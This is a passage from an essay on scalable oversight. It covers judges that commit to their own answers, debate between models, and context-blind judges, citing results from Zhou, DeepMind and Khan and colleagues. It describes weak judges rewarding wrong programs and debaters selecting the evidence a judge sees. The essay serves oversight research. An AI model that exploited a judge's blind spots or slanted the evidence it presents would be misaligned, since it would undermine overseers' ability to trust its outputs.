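Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. A less capable judge doesn't have this protection. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far the judges' approval exceeded the share that worked. Having the judges write their own solutions first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

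The method also can't train a solver to outperform its judge. The judge in the DeepMind experiment solved 67% of the problems. If it had accepted only answers that matched its own, it could not have rewarded a correct answer to a problem it got wrong. Debate is meant for those problems. Zhou describes debate as a separate, complementary method, because an opponent can expose an error that the judge would not find alone.

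For a context-blind judge, the missing ingredient is evidence. Asked whether the captain knew about the cracked hull, a judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. With two possible answers, a judge who commits in advance accepts a correct answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *s*. The advantage of being correct is therefore

*s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

When a judge guesses, *s* is 0.5, so correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average and training favors neither. With the people who judged Khan and colleagues' debates, correct answers had an advantage of 0.2 when the judges had no transcript and 0.76 after they read one. Making these judges commit to a verdict before the debate would have removed most of that advantage.

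Since Khan and colleagues' model judges did best with quotations alone, a context-blind judge could still read the verified quotations from both sides and commit to a written answer before reading what the debaters say about them. The quotations would supply some of the missing evidence, although the debaters would still choose which lines the judge sees.
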